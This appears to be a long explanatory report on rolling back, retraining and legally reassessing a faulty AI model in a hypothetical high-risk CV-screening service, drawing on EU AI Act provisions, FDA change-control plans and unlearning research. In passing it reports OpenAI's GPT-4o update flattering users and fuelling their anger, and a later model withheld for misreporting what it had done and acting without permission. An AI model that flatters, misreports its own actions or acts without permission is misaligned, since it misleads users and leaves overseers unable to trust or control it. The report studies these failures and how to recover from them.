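| Part | What can go wrong if it stays as it was under the new version |
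|---|---|
| Prompt | The old model gets instructions written for the new one, perhaps to use a tool it doesn't have |
| Filters | A filter expects the new output format and throws away valid scores |
| Thresholds | The old model scores everybody 4 points lower, so a cut-off of 60 rejects people who would have passed its own cut-off of 56 |
| Search index | The index describes documents by numbers from the new model, so the old model finds the wrong ones |
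| Persistent memory | The old model reads notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Training state | The next update differs from the one the old version would have received |
| Human review | Recruiters check one rejection in 50, as they did for the new version, although the old one needed one in ten |

The training state is easy to forget because it doesn't affect the system's current scores. Many training programs store running averages for each weight, which help set the size of the next adjustment. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two models with the same weights but different averages will learn differently. A restored version that will keep learning therefore needs its saved averages as well as its weights.

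Most of these parts can share a package with one version number, as long as nobody changes a part without giving the package a new number. Security filters are an exception because the newest version is usually the safest. Persistent memory is another, because restoring last month's copy would also delete every preference that employers have entered since. If each note in memory is labelled with the version that wrote it, the provider can block the notes from versions 194 to 212 and keep what employers entered.

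### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of an AI model is OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

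According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

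Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and a small number of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

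The user trial was probably unlikely to reveal this fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had pushed the model towards flattery in training. A CV service that judged a new version by how often recruiters agreed with its scores would have a similar blind spot.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early results for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The faulty version was therefore live for about five days, only one of which was spent on the rollback.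 This is OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for how much the new prompt helped or how many people the update harmed.

A day is too long for a high-risk system to keep running a faulty version. If the CV provider moved traffic evenly to the old version over 24 hours, the faulty one would still process 12 hours' worth of CVs. At 540 wrongful rejections an hour, that is 6,480 people. OpenAI's prompt change is a better example, since it reduced the harm within hours and gave engineers time to do the rest carefully. The CV provider could first hold automatic rejections or halt the service, then load the old version.

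Rolling back also did nothing to prevent the next update from having the same fault. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception block a release even when other measurements looked good. There is some evidence that it kept this promise. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

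### Why the fault can return with the next update

A rollback replaces the model but leaves the data that the faulty version helped to produce. Suppose the CV provider restores version 193 and switches the nightly training back on. The pipeline will then train the model on the 19 nights of recruiters' decisions collected since that version. The same decisions turned version 193 into version 212, so the result will be close to version 212.

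Removing the batch of data that caused the fault isn't enough, because data collected while the faulty version was running can carry the fault too. Suppose an employer accidentally uploaded old decisions with the results reversed, and these produced the fault in version 194. For the next 18 days, recruiters everywhere saw distorted rankings and mostly followed them. Their decisions were honest and look normal in the records, but they reflect the distorted rankings. Similarly, if OpenAI trained any later model on the thumbs-up ratings that users gave the flattering version of ChatGPT, that model would learn to flatter too.

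The provider therefore has to use the version labels on its training records to exclude every decision that a score from versions 194 to 212 may have influenced. Decisions that recruiters made without seeing a score can stay, and they give the restored version some clean recent data to learn from.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

Excluding the bad data from future training leaves the provider with an old model. To get a current model without the fault, the provider can retrain without the bad data or try machine unlearning, which changes the existing model to remove the effect of certain data.

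Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. Untraining, in their terms, removes the effect of particular examples, to match the model that training would have produced without them. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes a behaviour, to match the model that training would have produced if the data had contained no examples of that behaviour, including those nobody has found. The CV provider needs unlearning in this stricter sense, because if it identifies 60% of the distorted decisions and removes their effect perfectly, the model will still have learned from the other 40% to mark down career breaks.

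Retraining from scratch has the same limit. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) corrupted the training data of image classifiers in three ways, then tested various repair methods with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples identified. Retraining without the identified examples failed when enough unidentified ones remained, and it failed more suddenly when the bad examples shared a pattern. Random labelling mistakes affect little beyond the mislabelled examples, but a model can relearn a pattern, such as a penalty for career breaks, from a few cases and apply it well beyond them.

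Their own method, REM, steers the remaining corruption into newly added parts of the network and then switches those parts off. It was the only method that did well in all the cases, though the tests used small image models. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that the influence of near-copies of the bad data also survives most unlearning methods, and that even retraining from scratch is less effective than people expect.

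If the provider can identify the bad data, it may be able to repeat the training without it. Abdullah X did this with a training program that logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saved the model at intervals. To remove examples, the program loaded a copy saved before the first of them was used, then repeated every later step with their contribution set to zero. For a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit. The log was less than 0.04% of the size of one saved copy.

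How much training the program has to repeat depends on where the bad examples are. If m of them are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, it has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. In the test with 2.8 billion parameters, where 5% of the examples were bad, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training took 3,183.

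This method suits the CV service unusually well because the service has stored version 193, and all its distorted decisions come after that version. It therefore needs to repeat only 19 of the year's 365 nights of training. However, the method works only if the service has kept the logs from the start, and Abdullah X tested it only on single graphics chips. The service also can't use the replay to find out what recruiters would have decided if they had seen fair scores.

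Approximate unlearning avoids the replay. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old version to estimate what the bad data did. They train the old version briefly on the bad data alone, note how its weights change, and subtract that change from the current model:

repaired weights = current weights − α × (old weights after the bad data − old weights)

The number α controls the size of the correction. Rezaei and colleagues tested the repair on a language model that answered 64.8% of questions about well-known people and things correctly. Training on false documents reduced this to 44.3%, and the repair raised it to 64.0%. Of two standard methods that don't use an old version, one raised it to 48.5% and the other lowered it further, to 26.1%. However, Rezaei and colleagues knew exactly which documents were false, and the CV provider might not.

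Another method, described in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need the original training data, which a provider may have had to delete under its contracts. It uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption instead. For simple statistical models, such as a basic credit score, the method in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) produces results close to those of retraining while needing much less access to the data.

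The provider has to test for the specific fault, whichever method it chooses. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found several that restored a model's accuracy on ordinary test images while the bad behaviour remained. An average over all applicants could similarly hide a penalty for career breaks.

The times below are rough estimates for a service like the CV provider's.

| Method | What it needs | Time | Main weakness |
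|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an old version | A stored version without the fault | Minutes to a day | Loses what the model has learned since |
| Retrain from an old version | The same, plus labels that identify the bad data | Hours to days | Any bad data left in can bring the fault back |
| Retrain from scratch | All the training data | Days to months | The same, at a much higher cost |
| Unlearn | Examples of the bad data, and preferably an old version | Hours, plus careful testing | May leave the fault in place while other results improve |

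In an emergency, restoring an old version is the best choice because it is fast and people have experience with that version. The provider can then retrain from it without the same time pressure. Unlearning makes most sense when no stored version is good enough, for instance because the bad data entered the model a year ago. Retraining and unlearning both produce a version that has never been in service, so its legal status needs to be checked separately.

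### When other systems rely on the scores

A rollback can also disrupt systems that the provider doesn't control. In Schnurr's hospital, the ward alarm system and the anaesthetic advice system rely on risk ratings from a third system, so an update to that third system can disrupt both. A fourth system, which manages beds and discharges, uses the ward system's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

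Now suppose the hospital has adapted to such an update. The old version rated a typical elderly patient's risk at 8%, and the new one rates it at 5%. The ward system used to monitor everyone rated at 6% or more especially closely, so its vendor lowered the limit to 4% to suit the new ratings. A month later, the rating system is found to have a fault in another group of patients, and its vendor goes back to the old version. The old ratings return, but the ward system still has the new limit. It now closely monitors many patients rated at 4% or 5%, which had always meant low risk under the old version. The alarms multiply and nurses begin to ignore them. The anaesthesia system becomes more cautious with elderly patients again, and the bed system may keep people in hospital longer.

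The rating system's vendor has restored a version that worked well for years, and the rollback passes the vendor's own tests. But the system's surroundings have changed since that version was last in use, as they had at Knight.

The ratings also outlast the version that produced them. A patient who had surgery two days before the rollback is still on the ward with a rating of 5% from the new version, next to a similar patient with 8% from the old one. The hospital has to rate every current patient again or mark each rating with its version, so that the ward system can apply the right limit.

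It is probably safest to prepare the ward system first. Its vendor can have the old 6% limit ready and switch to it at the moment the ratings change. If the vendors can't coordinate that precisely, the ward could watch every patient closely for a few hours, which causes more false alarms but doesn't depend on the ratings. Before any of this, the old rating system can run in the background on current patients so staff can count how many alarms it would cause. The anaesthesia system should keep the rating it has until an operation is over.

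The CV provider has 400 customers in the same position as the ward. One employer may have set its software to invite every applicant who scores above 70, a cutoff it chose based on version 212's scores. If version 193 gives scores that are 4 points lower, that employer will invite fewer people without having changed anything. The rollback notice should therefore give the exact time of the change and describe how scores will shift, so that employers can adjust their cutoffs before the old version starts scoring.

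## Checking whether the version going back into service is still the one that was assessed

A version that works may still need a new legal assessment before it returns to service. The provider assessed the CV service against the AI Act once, before launch, and the service has changed every night since. The provider can restore a version immediately if that assessment covers it. Otherwise, the provider must assess the version first, even if the 400 employers are waiting for their scores.

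### The first assessment

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which include data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The procedure depends on the type of system (AESIA, 2025). For example, a smart insulin pump follows the procedure in medical device law, which may involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to check products.

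Providers of hiring systems assess themselves. They check that their quality management complies with Article 17, compare their technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and check that they develop and monitor the system as the documentation describes. They then sign a declaration of conformity. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, signing makes them responsible for the system's compliance, and they must keep the declaration up to date.

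A new assessment is therefore less of an obstacle for the CV service than it might be for an insulin pump, because the provider can start it the same afternoon without waiting for an outside assessor. But nobody outside the company checks the provider's conclusion before the service starts scoring applicants again.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A change planned in that assessment is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it affects compliance or purpose.

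"Affects" is vague, but it probably covers any change that puts the earlier finding of compliance in doubt. If it covered only changes that make a compliant system non-compliant, the Act would require new assessments only for systems that are bound to fail them, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports the wider reading, since the recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals help to interpret a law but don't bind as its articles do, so a provider could still argue for a narrower meaning.

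The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one. According to paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, even if the same customers go on using the system. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If the weights changed, the provider would have to test accuracy and bias again, but could keep the description of how a recruiter overrides a score.

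### The exception for systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) exempts certain changes to systems that continue to learn after launch from reassessment. Without this exemption, the CV service might need 365 assessments a year. The provider must have determined the exempt changes at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what that documentation must contain. Point 2(f) requires a detailed description of the planned changes to the system and its performance, and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant throughout, so a sentence such as "the model improves continuously" would not be enough. Point 2(g) requires test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, which must also cover the planned changes.

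The article's exception covers planned changes to a learning system without requiring that learning caused them, so it can cover a planned rollback. A court might read it more narrowly, because the recital describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas an engineer restores an old version by hand. Even then, a planned rollback would fall outside the general definition, because the provider foresaw it.

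The limits in the plan need a fixed point of comparison. In the earlier drift example, the career-break gap grew by 5% a night, from about half a point in version 169 to 4 points in version 212. The largest single step was the last:

4 − 4/1.05 ≈ 0.19 points

All of those updates would have been allowed under a plan that let each night's version differ from the previous one by up to 0.2 points. They would have stopped after version 169 if the plan had instead required every version to stay within half a point of version 1, the one the provider assessed. By that standard, version 212 is outside what the provider assessed, and the provider may have been running a substantially modified system for weeks before anyone ordered the halt.

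### Returning to last week's version

Suppose version 212 turns out to be faulty and the provider wants to restore version 205, which is a week older and stayed within the plan's limits. The plan describes nightly training but doesn't mention rollback.

One can argue that rolling the model back seven nights at once needs a new assessment. The plan only lets the model move forward one night at a time, so the provider didn't plan for this change. The restored version will also lack a week of training that its connected software and customers may have come to rely on.

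However, an unplanned change counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or alters the purpose. Version 205 complied a week ago, and the tests from its release are on file. Article 20 also requires a provider to bring a non-compliant system into conformity immediately, which would be difficult if every return to a compliant version had to wait for an assessment. The text better supports restoring version 205 without a new assessment, provided that the provider restores its whole package and the version was in fact within the limits. If the fault began in version 194, version 205 has it too, and this argument fails.

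### Returning to the version first assessed

Going back to version 1 looks like the safest choice legally, because the provider has already tested that version and described it in its documentation. There seems to be nothing left to assess.

But the purpose of the service may have changed since then. In one of Schnurr's variants, a retailer first uses a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it for every job it advertises. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this expansion within one listed use is large enough to count as a change of purpose. If the CV service launched for office jobs and the provider carried out a second assessment before offering it to hospitals, the first assessment does not cover nurses. Restoring version 1 for hospitals would then put it to a use nobody had assessed it for.

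The provider might also restore only the weights of version 1 and run them with the current prompts and filters, a combination that no assessment covers. If it restores the complete package for the original purpose, the text better supports treating version 1 as the assessed system, even after 211 nights out of service.

Confirming that the restored version is the one that was assessed settles only whether Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. Suppose the investigation finds that version 1 already marked down foreign nursing diplomas and that the original tests never covered them. The system hasn't been substantially modified, but the provider now has reason to think that version 1 breaches the Act. Despite its signed declaration, the provider is still responsible for compliance and must still correct the system. Restoring version 1 unchanged would be harder to defend than launching it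 was, since the provider now knows about the problem.

A known defect isn't always a breach. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and no screening system is free of errors. Version 1 might comply if the provider switched off automatic rejections and had recruiters read every CV with a foreign diploma. It would then matter whether the original assessment covered that arrangement.

### Releasing a repaired version outside the planned limits

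Suppose the provider retrains from version 193 without the distorted decisions and changes the training method to penalise any difference in score between CVs that are identical except for a career break. The gap falls to 0.1 points, but average scores move by 5 points, which is more than the 2 points the plan allows.

The provider could argue that this is a repair. According to Schnurr, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance under the Blue Guide if they don't affect compliance. The new version is fairer than the one it replaces, and an assessment would delay its release. Schnurr also warns against a definition so broad that it discourages providers from improving their systems.

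The case for a new assessment is stronger. The provider didn't plan the new training method, and a 5-point shift changes who gets an interview at every employer with a fixed cut-off. Removing one bias can introduce another, which the provider may not have tested for. Schnurr lists unlearning and retraining on new data among the changes that may affect compliance, and notes that the definition doesn't depend on whether risk goes up or down. The provider also chose the 2-point limit itself, as the range within which it could show that the system would comply.

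It can restore an older version or leave the CVs to recruiters in the meantime. Article 46 lets an authority authorise a system before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. An electricity grid controller might qualify, but a hiring service almost certainly wouldn't.

Trying the repaired version on 5% of real applicants may not avoid the rule either. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows real-world testing of high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a comparative test inside a live service counts as research or as deployment of the modified system. Running the repaired version in the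 background carries less risk, because its scores affect nobody.

### Adding an emergency filter

Whether a filter is a substantial modification depends largely on what it does. During the stop, an engineer might add a filter that prevents the service from automatically rejecting anyone with a career break and sends those CVs to a recruiter. The engineer might also add one that deletes all dates from the CVs before the model reads them.

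The definition has no exception for temporary or well-meant changes, although the provider can argue that either filter is a temporary safeguard against a known harm. Schnurr lists reconfiguring filters among the changes that can alter a system's risks. The provider also wrote the filter in a hurry, so it may not have tested it properly.

The text probably allows the first filter without a new assessment. This filter adds human review without changing the scores, so the earlier findings on accuracy still hold, although somebody should check that recruiters can handle the extra CVs. The second filter changes the model's input. It might hide career breaks but also prevent the model from distinguishing ten years of nursing from one, and a licence that expired in 2015 would look current. That puts the original accuracy tests in doubt, so the text is better read as requiring a new assessment.

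Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, takes a similar approach. As Schnurr describes it, the main test is whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. That law's definition has the same structure as the AI Act's, but the guidance covers only cybersecurity, so its method is more useful than its thresholds.

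An employer should be careful about adding such a filter itself. The European Commission's *Article 25* page confirms that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that put its own date-deleting program in front of the CV service could therefore become responsible for assessing the modified system. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such changes to its system.

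### Writing rollback into the plan

The provider can avoid most of these arguments by including rollback in its planned changes from the start. The entries below are one way to do this for the CV service.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted versions | Version 1 and any version from the last 60 nights that passed its release tests, each restored as a complete package with the latest security filters |
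| Performance limits, compared with version 1 | Average score within 2 points; career-break gap of at most 0.5 points |
| Triggers | Alarms from two independent monitors in the same hour, a failed daily test, or an order from the engineer on duty |
| Tests before return | 300 fixed CVs and 300 from the same day, with a report that a named employee dates and signs |
| If no version passes | Automatic rejections stay off, recruiters read the CVs, and the provider begins a new assessment |

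The test's pass mark should be stricter than the limit. If the test measures the career-break gap only to within 0.1 points, a version has to score 0.4 or less for the provider to be confident that the true gap is within the 0.5 limit.

At launch, the provider can test the rollback procedure but not the later versions, which don't exist yet. It could train the model on old decisions for 60 simulated nights, introduce a fault on the fortieth, and check whether the rollback restores a version within the limits. It should repeat this with the security filters switched on, since the plan combines old weights with new filters. The signed results would go into the documentation under point 2(g).

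Schnurr describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad one reduces the need for later reassessments. But the provider has to show compliance across the whole range it permits. A plan that allowed any older version and any shift in scores would determine almost nothing in advance, and an authority could reasonably reject it. A narrow plan is easier to justify but more likely to fail in an emergency. Sixty nights would be just enough for the drift example, in which version 160 was the cautious choice.

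The provider can't write the plan after the fault appears, since Article 43(4) refers to changes determined at the initial assessment. If the plan leaves out rollback, the provider can add it as part of a new assessment, ideally before anything goes wrong. After using the plan, the provider also has to update its records, because Annex IV requires the documentation to identify the version and its relation to earlier ones and to describe relevant changes over the system's life. Recording the restored package as "version 193, restored on 4 May to replace version 212" would be much clearer than calling it version 213.

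A change plan for one system may not protect the systems that rely on it. In Schnurr's hospital example, the update that disrupts the ward system follows a change plan declared in advance, so it is unlikely to be a substantial modification on its own. Annex IV calls for a description of how a system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. A provider could use that description to identify whom to warn before a planned rollback.

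### What official guidance has yet to settle

Schnurr's June 2026 paper supports the central idea behind such a plan. Schnurr concludes that performance changes from continued learning may fall outside the substantial modification rule if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

It remains unclear whether many routine updates count as substantial modifications. For example, an HR department might periodically retrain its screening model on the latest twelve months of applications, slightly changing how well it performs for different demographic groups. The kind of data and the model's functions stay the same, but the change could still affect compliance. Schnurr asks the AI Office for criteria and for lists of changes that do and don't count, like the examples and flowchart that already exist for medical device software in the EU.

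Schnurr recommends generally keeping routine changes outside the rule. To deal with gradual drift, the AI Office could require periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), which published the paper, discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported the series. It says they are not responsible for the content and that the views are the author's own. The recommendation on routine changes deserves some caution, because a narrow definition would benefit companies that update their software often. However, the periodic check would create work for the same companies, and Schnurr's reading of the learning exception follows the wording of the Act closely.

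*Article 96* requires the Commission to develop guidelines on how to apply the provisions on substantial modification. The Commission asked about the concept in a consultation, to which the industry alliance AIOTI replied in *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025). In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that these cover only which systems are high-risk and that guidance on the obligations will follow. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the guidelines the Commission plans to issue. As of early December, there is no sign that the Commission has published them, so a provider preparing for December 2027 has to rely on its own reading of the provisions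 and write down its reasons.

### The American change control plans

The United States has more experience with planned changes, at least for medical software. A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device, and the maker submits it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of an earlier edition of the agency's advice, explains the legal basis, which Congress added in December 2022. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission for each one.

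The FDA's current edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a three-part plan that describes the modifications, sets out how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The second part, the modification protocol, contains most of the safeguards. According to StarFish Medical, it covers how the maker collects and checks data, what triggers retraining, which parts of the model may change, and which test thresholds a modification must meet. The maker sets those thresholds in advance so that it can't relax them after a disappointing result.

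In the impact assessment, as the consultancy The FDA Group describes it, the maker compares the device after each individual modification with the unmodified device, and also considers the modifications' combined effect. Considering the combined effect addresses the same problem as Schnurr's periodic check, but the maker has to do it before the first update.

Before release, a plan's acceptance thresholds should keep out a modification that performs badly. After release, the law allows the FDA to require notification if a device doesn't function as intended under its plan. A notice doesn't restore a working version, though, so a maker would be wise to include a way to return to an earlier version in its update procedures. A maker that makes a change outside the plan loses the plan's protection. JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs* quotes the agency's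 warning, in a draft covering devices generally, that deviations "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

The main difference from the CV service is that the FDA reviews a plan before the maker can use it. A European hiring company approves its own plan, and an authority may not look at it until after an incident. The American guidance also treats automatic and manual updates alike, so there is no need to decide whether an engineer's rollback counts as learning.

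Other countries are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) on 6 August 2026. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the document keeps planned changes within the software's original purpose and stresses version control, so that regulators and makers know which version was authorised. A maker that revises an authorised plan will probably need a new authorisation. A CV provider that wanted to widen its limits during a halt should expect to need one too.

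There is little evidence on how companies use the plans. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence said at a 2025 conference that companies still propose plans for changes that never needed a submission, according to the trade publication RAPS. RAPS also reported her saying on another occasion that some companies "shoot for the moon" and try to change a device's intended use. Both mistakes suggest that companies find it hard to judge how broad a plan should be.

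The public records are often too brief to help with this check. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* describes one cleared plan, for the sleep-analysis software SleepStageML, that allows changes to the signal processing, the machine-learning model and the signal quality check. It finds less detail on other devices. It also quotes a specialist who sees potential in the plans but compares them with an earlier FDA programme that attracted fewer companies than expected. These reports cover what companies request and what the FDA clears, but not how often an update under a plan has failed or how quickly the maker got a working version back into use.

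## Restarting the service

To restart the CV service, the provider needs more than a version that works and complies with the Act. For example, the three instances that never confirmed the halt may still be scoring applications on version 212. If the provider starts the other 57 on version 193, applicants for the same job could be scored by different versions.

The AI Act doesn't say who may end a halt or on what evidence. EU law is more explicit about factory machines. Under the Machinery Regulation, somebody must deliberately operate a control to start a machine or restart it after any stoppage. An emergency stop stays in force until somebody releases it, and releasing it "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting".

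Resetting a machine's emergency stop should not restart the machine, because a mechanic's hand may still be inside. In the CV service, an engineer might clear the stop to load a single test instance. If the same command also restored the target of 60 instances, the faulty version could start scoring CVs again. The provider should therefore use one command to remove the block and another to start a named version with a stated share of the traffic.

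The regulation makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. The CV service could make a similar exception. If leases expire because the control plane was down for a minute, the outage gives no reason to doubt the scores, and the instances can restart on their own once renewals resume. If a person or a monitor ordered the halt, a person should restart the service.

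Several parties may also have stopped the service for different reasons. Suppose a hospital stops using the service at 2 pm, and the provider shuts it down for everyone at 3 pm and restarts it at 6 pm. If the restart reconnected all 400 employers, it would override the hospital's decision. It is better to record each stop as a separate hold that only the party that placed it can lift. The service would then score an employer's applications only when no hold on them remains.

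### Who approves the restart

One engineer should be able to halt the service alone, but restarting it should require two people, at least one of whom isn't responsible for the service's revenue. Recruiters handle the applications while the service is stopped, so there is usually time to phone a second person.

Whoever approves the restart needs to know what caused the fault and have reason to believe it is gone. They also need confirmation that every old instance has stopped, that the clean-up of half-done tasks has finished, and that the provider may legally run the chosen version. Finally, the stop mechanism has to work again. Engineers may have impaired it during the emergency by revoking credentials, changing settings by hand or lengthening leases to keep something running. Starting one instance and halting it is a quick check.

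After rolling back a GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, considering both measurements and testers' judgement. A restart is a launch under time pressure and deserves the same care. The approvers should record the version, the test results, any objections and the signs that would trigger another halt. Recording objections matters because OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts.

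### When nobody has found the cause

Finding the cause can take longer than employers can go without the service. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm one of the three faults in Claude Code. The fault made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

OpenAI went back to the earlier GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong. That was reasonable because the evidence pointed to the update, and the older version had behaved better. Rolling back is riskier when the fault might lie outside the version being replaced, for instance in another company's model that reads the CVs first.

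A provider can also restart without the part it suspects. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did something similar after an outage in October 2025, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A flaw in automatic software had erased the internet address of an important database. Engineers restored the address by hand, disabled the software worldwide, and planned to fix the flaw before switching the software back on. The CV service could return without automatic rejections or without its stored notes.

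Suppose the provider has replaced the version and blocked the suspect notes, but still thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault remains. By the earlier estimates of harm, a full restart would then wrongly reject 54 people an hour on average. If everything were left to recruiters, 45 people an hour would lose their chance. Restarting with automatic rejections held would harm about 23 an hour, which makes it the best option. A full restart becomes the best choice only if the chance of a remaining fault is below the earlier threshold of about 1.4%.

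Employers will press for a full restart, especially if their vacancies close that night. McEachran argues that organisations need a plan for losing the AI they rely on, and an employer that can call in temporary recruiters will find it easier to wait. The provider can help by announcing when it will next decide whether to restart. Promising a restart time instead would put pressure on the approvers to meet it, even if the tests go badly.

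Engineers at Google resisted pressure to restart quickly on 20 October 2026, after a power failure in London shut down a zone, one part of a cloud region. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 am, but storage devices had shut down abruptly and were still recovering. Google Cloud (2026) reports that staff chose not to restore services that would have made the storage problems worse. After checking the storage, they began gradually letting traffic back at 11:45 am.

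### A staged restart

In a staged restart, the provider first sends a small share of applications to the restored version and leaves the rest to recruiters. It increases the share if no fault appears. If a fault affects a proportion p of outputs at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 outputs, the chance of it appearing at least once in 3,000 outputs is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. At peak load, 5% of the CV service's traffic is one application every four seconds, so this stage takes 3 hours 20 minutes to produce 3,000 outputs.

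| Share of traffic | Applications scored | Time at peak load | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 300 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 30,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The fault rate in the last column for each stage would affect about three people during that stage. Rarer faults can easily go undetected. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 outputs has a 74% chance of not appearing at all in the 5% stage, and at full load it would harm nearly two people an hour.

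The provider should measure each stage in applications rather than hours. At the quiet-night rate of one application every two seconds, the 5% stage would take more than 33 hours.

The formula also works only if somebody recognises every faulty output. If recruiters notice only one in ten, the provider needs 30,000 applications to get the same 95%. Reading all 3,000 CVs in the 5% stage would take recruiters 100 hours at two minutes each, or 15 minutes per employer if all 400 share the work. That seems reasonable for a restart after a serious fault.

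Which applications go first also matters. If the provider starts with 20 of its 400 employers, the hospital with the wrong note has only a 5% chance of being among them. OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, but volunteers may differ from other customers. Picking applications at random would reach more employers, though a model might then assess one applicant for a job while a recruiter assesses another. Picking vacancies at random avoids this, because everyone who applies for the same job gets the same treatment. The provider can also add a few vacancies of the kind where the fault first appeared.

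Each stage should have a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of applications, because some faults take time to develop, however many outputs the provider checks. Short sessions would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after an hour of idleness. For changes that might make the tool less capable, Anthropic has since promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. In the CV service, a booking may wait six hours for an applicant to choose a time, and a wrong note does no harm until an instance reads it.

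### Faults that no single score reveals

A recruiter who reads one rejected CV can't tell whether the model is biased. Suppose the restored version rejects 50% of applicants without a career break and 53% of those with one, and one applicant in ten has had a break. The 5% stage would include about 300 applicants with a break. With so few, even a fair version would show a gap of three points or more against them about one time in six by chance.

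Detecting this gap with a 5% risk of missing it and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 33,000 applications, or 37 hours at 5% of peak traffic. By then the service would have scored about 3,300 people with career breaks. The result could still be disputed, because applicants with breaks may on average have less of the experience a job requires.

Anthropic similarly found it hard to distinguish users' first complaints about Claude Code from the normal variation in feedback. It had also tested one of the harmful changes, an instruction to write shorter answers, for several weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

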